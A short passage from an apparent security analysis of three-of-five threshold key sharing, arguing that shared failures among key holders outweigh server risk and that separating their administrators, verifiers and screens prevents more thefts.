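A three-of-five split is therefore worth having from the start, but moving to seven holders or a higher threshold is rarely the best next step. If the chance of a shared failure is 1%, the holders become the larger risk again once q falls below about 1.1%. Giving them separate administrators, verifiers and screens is then likely to prevent more thefts than further work on the servers.
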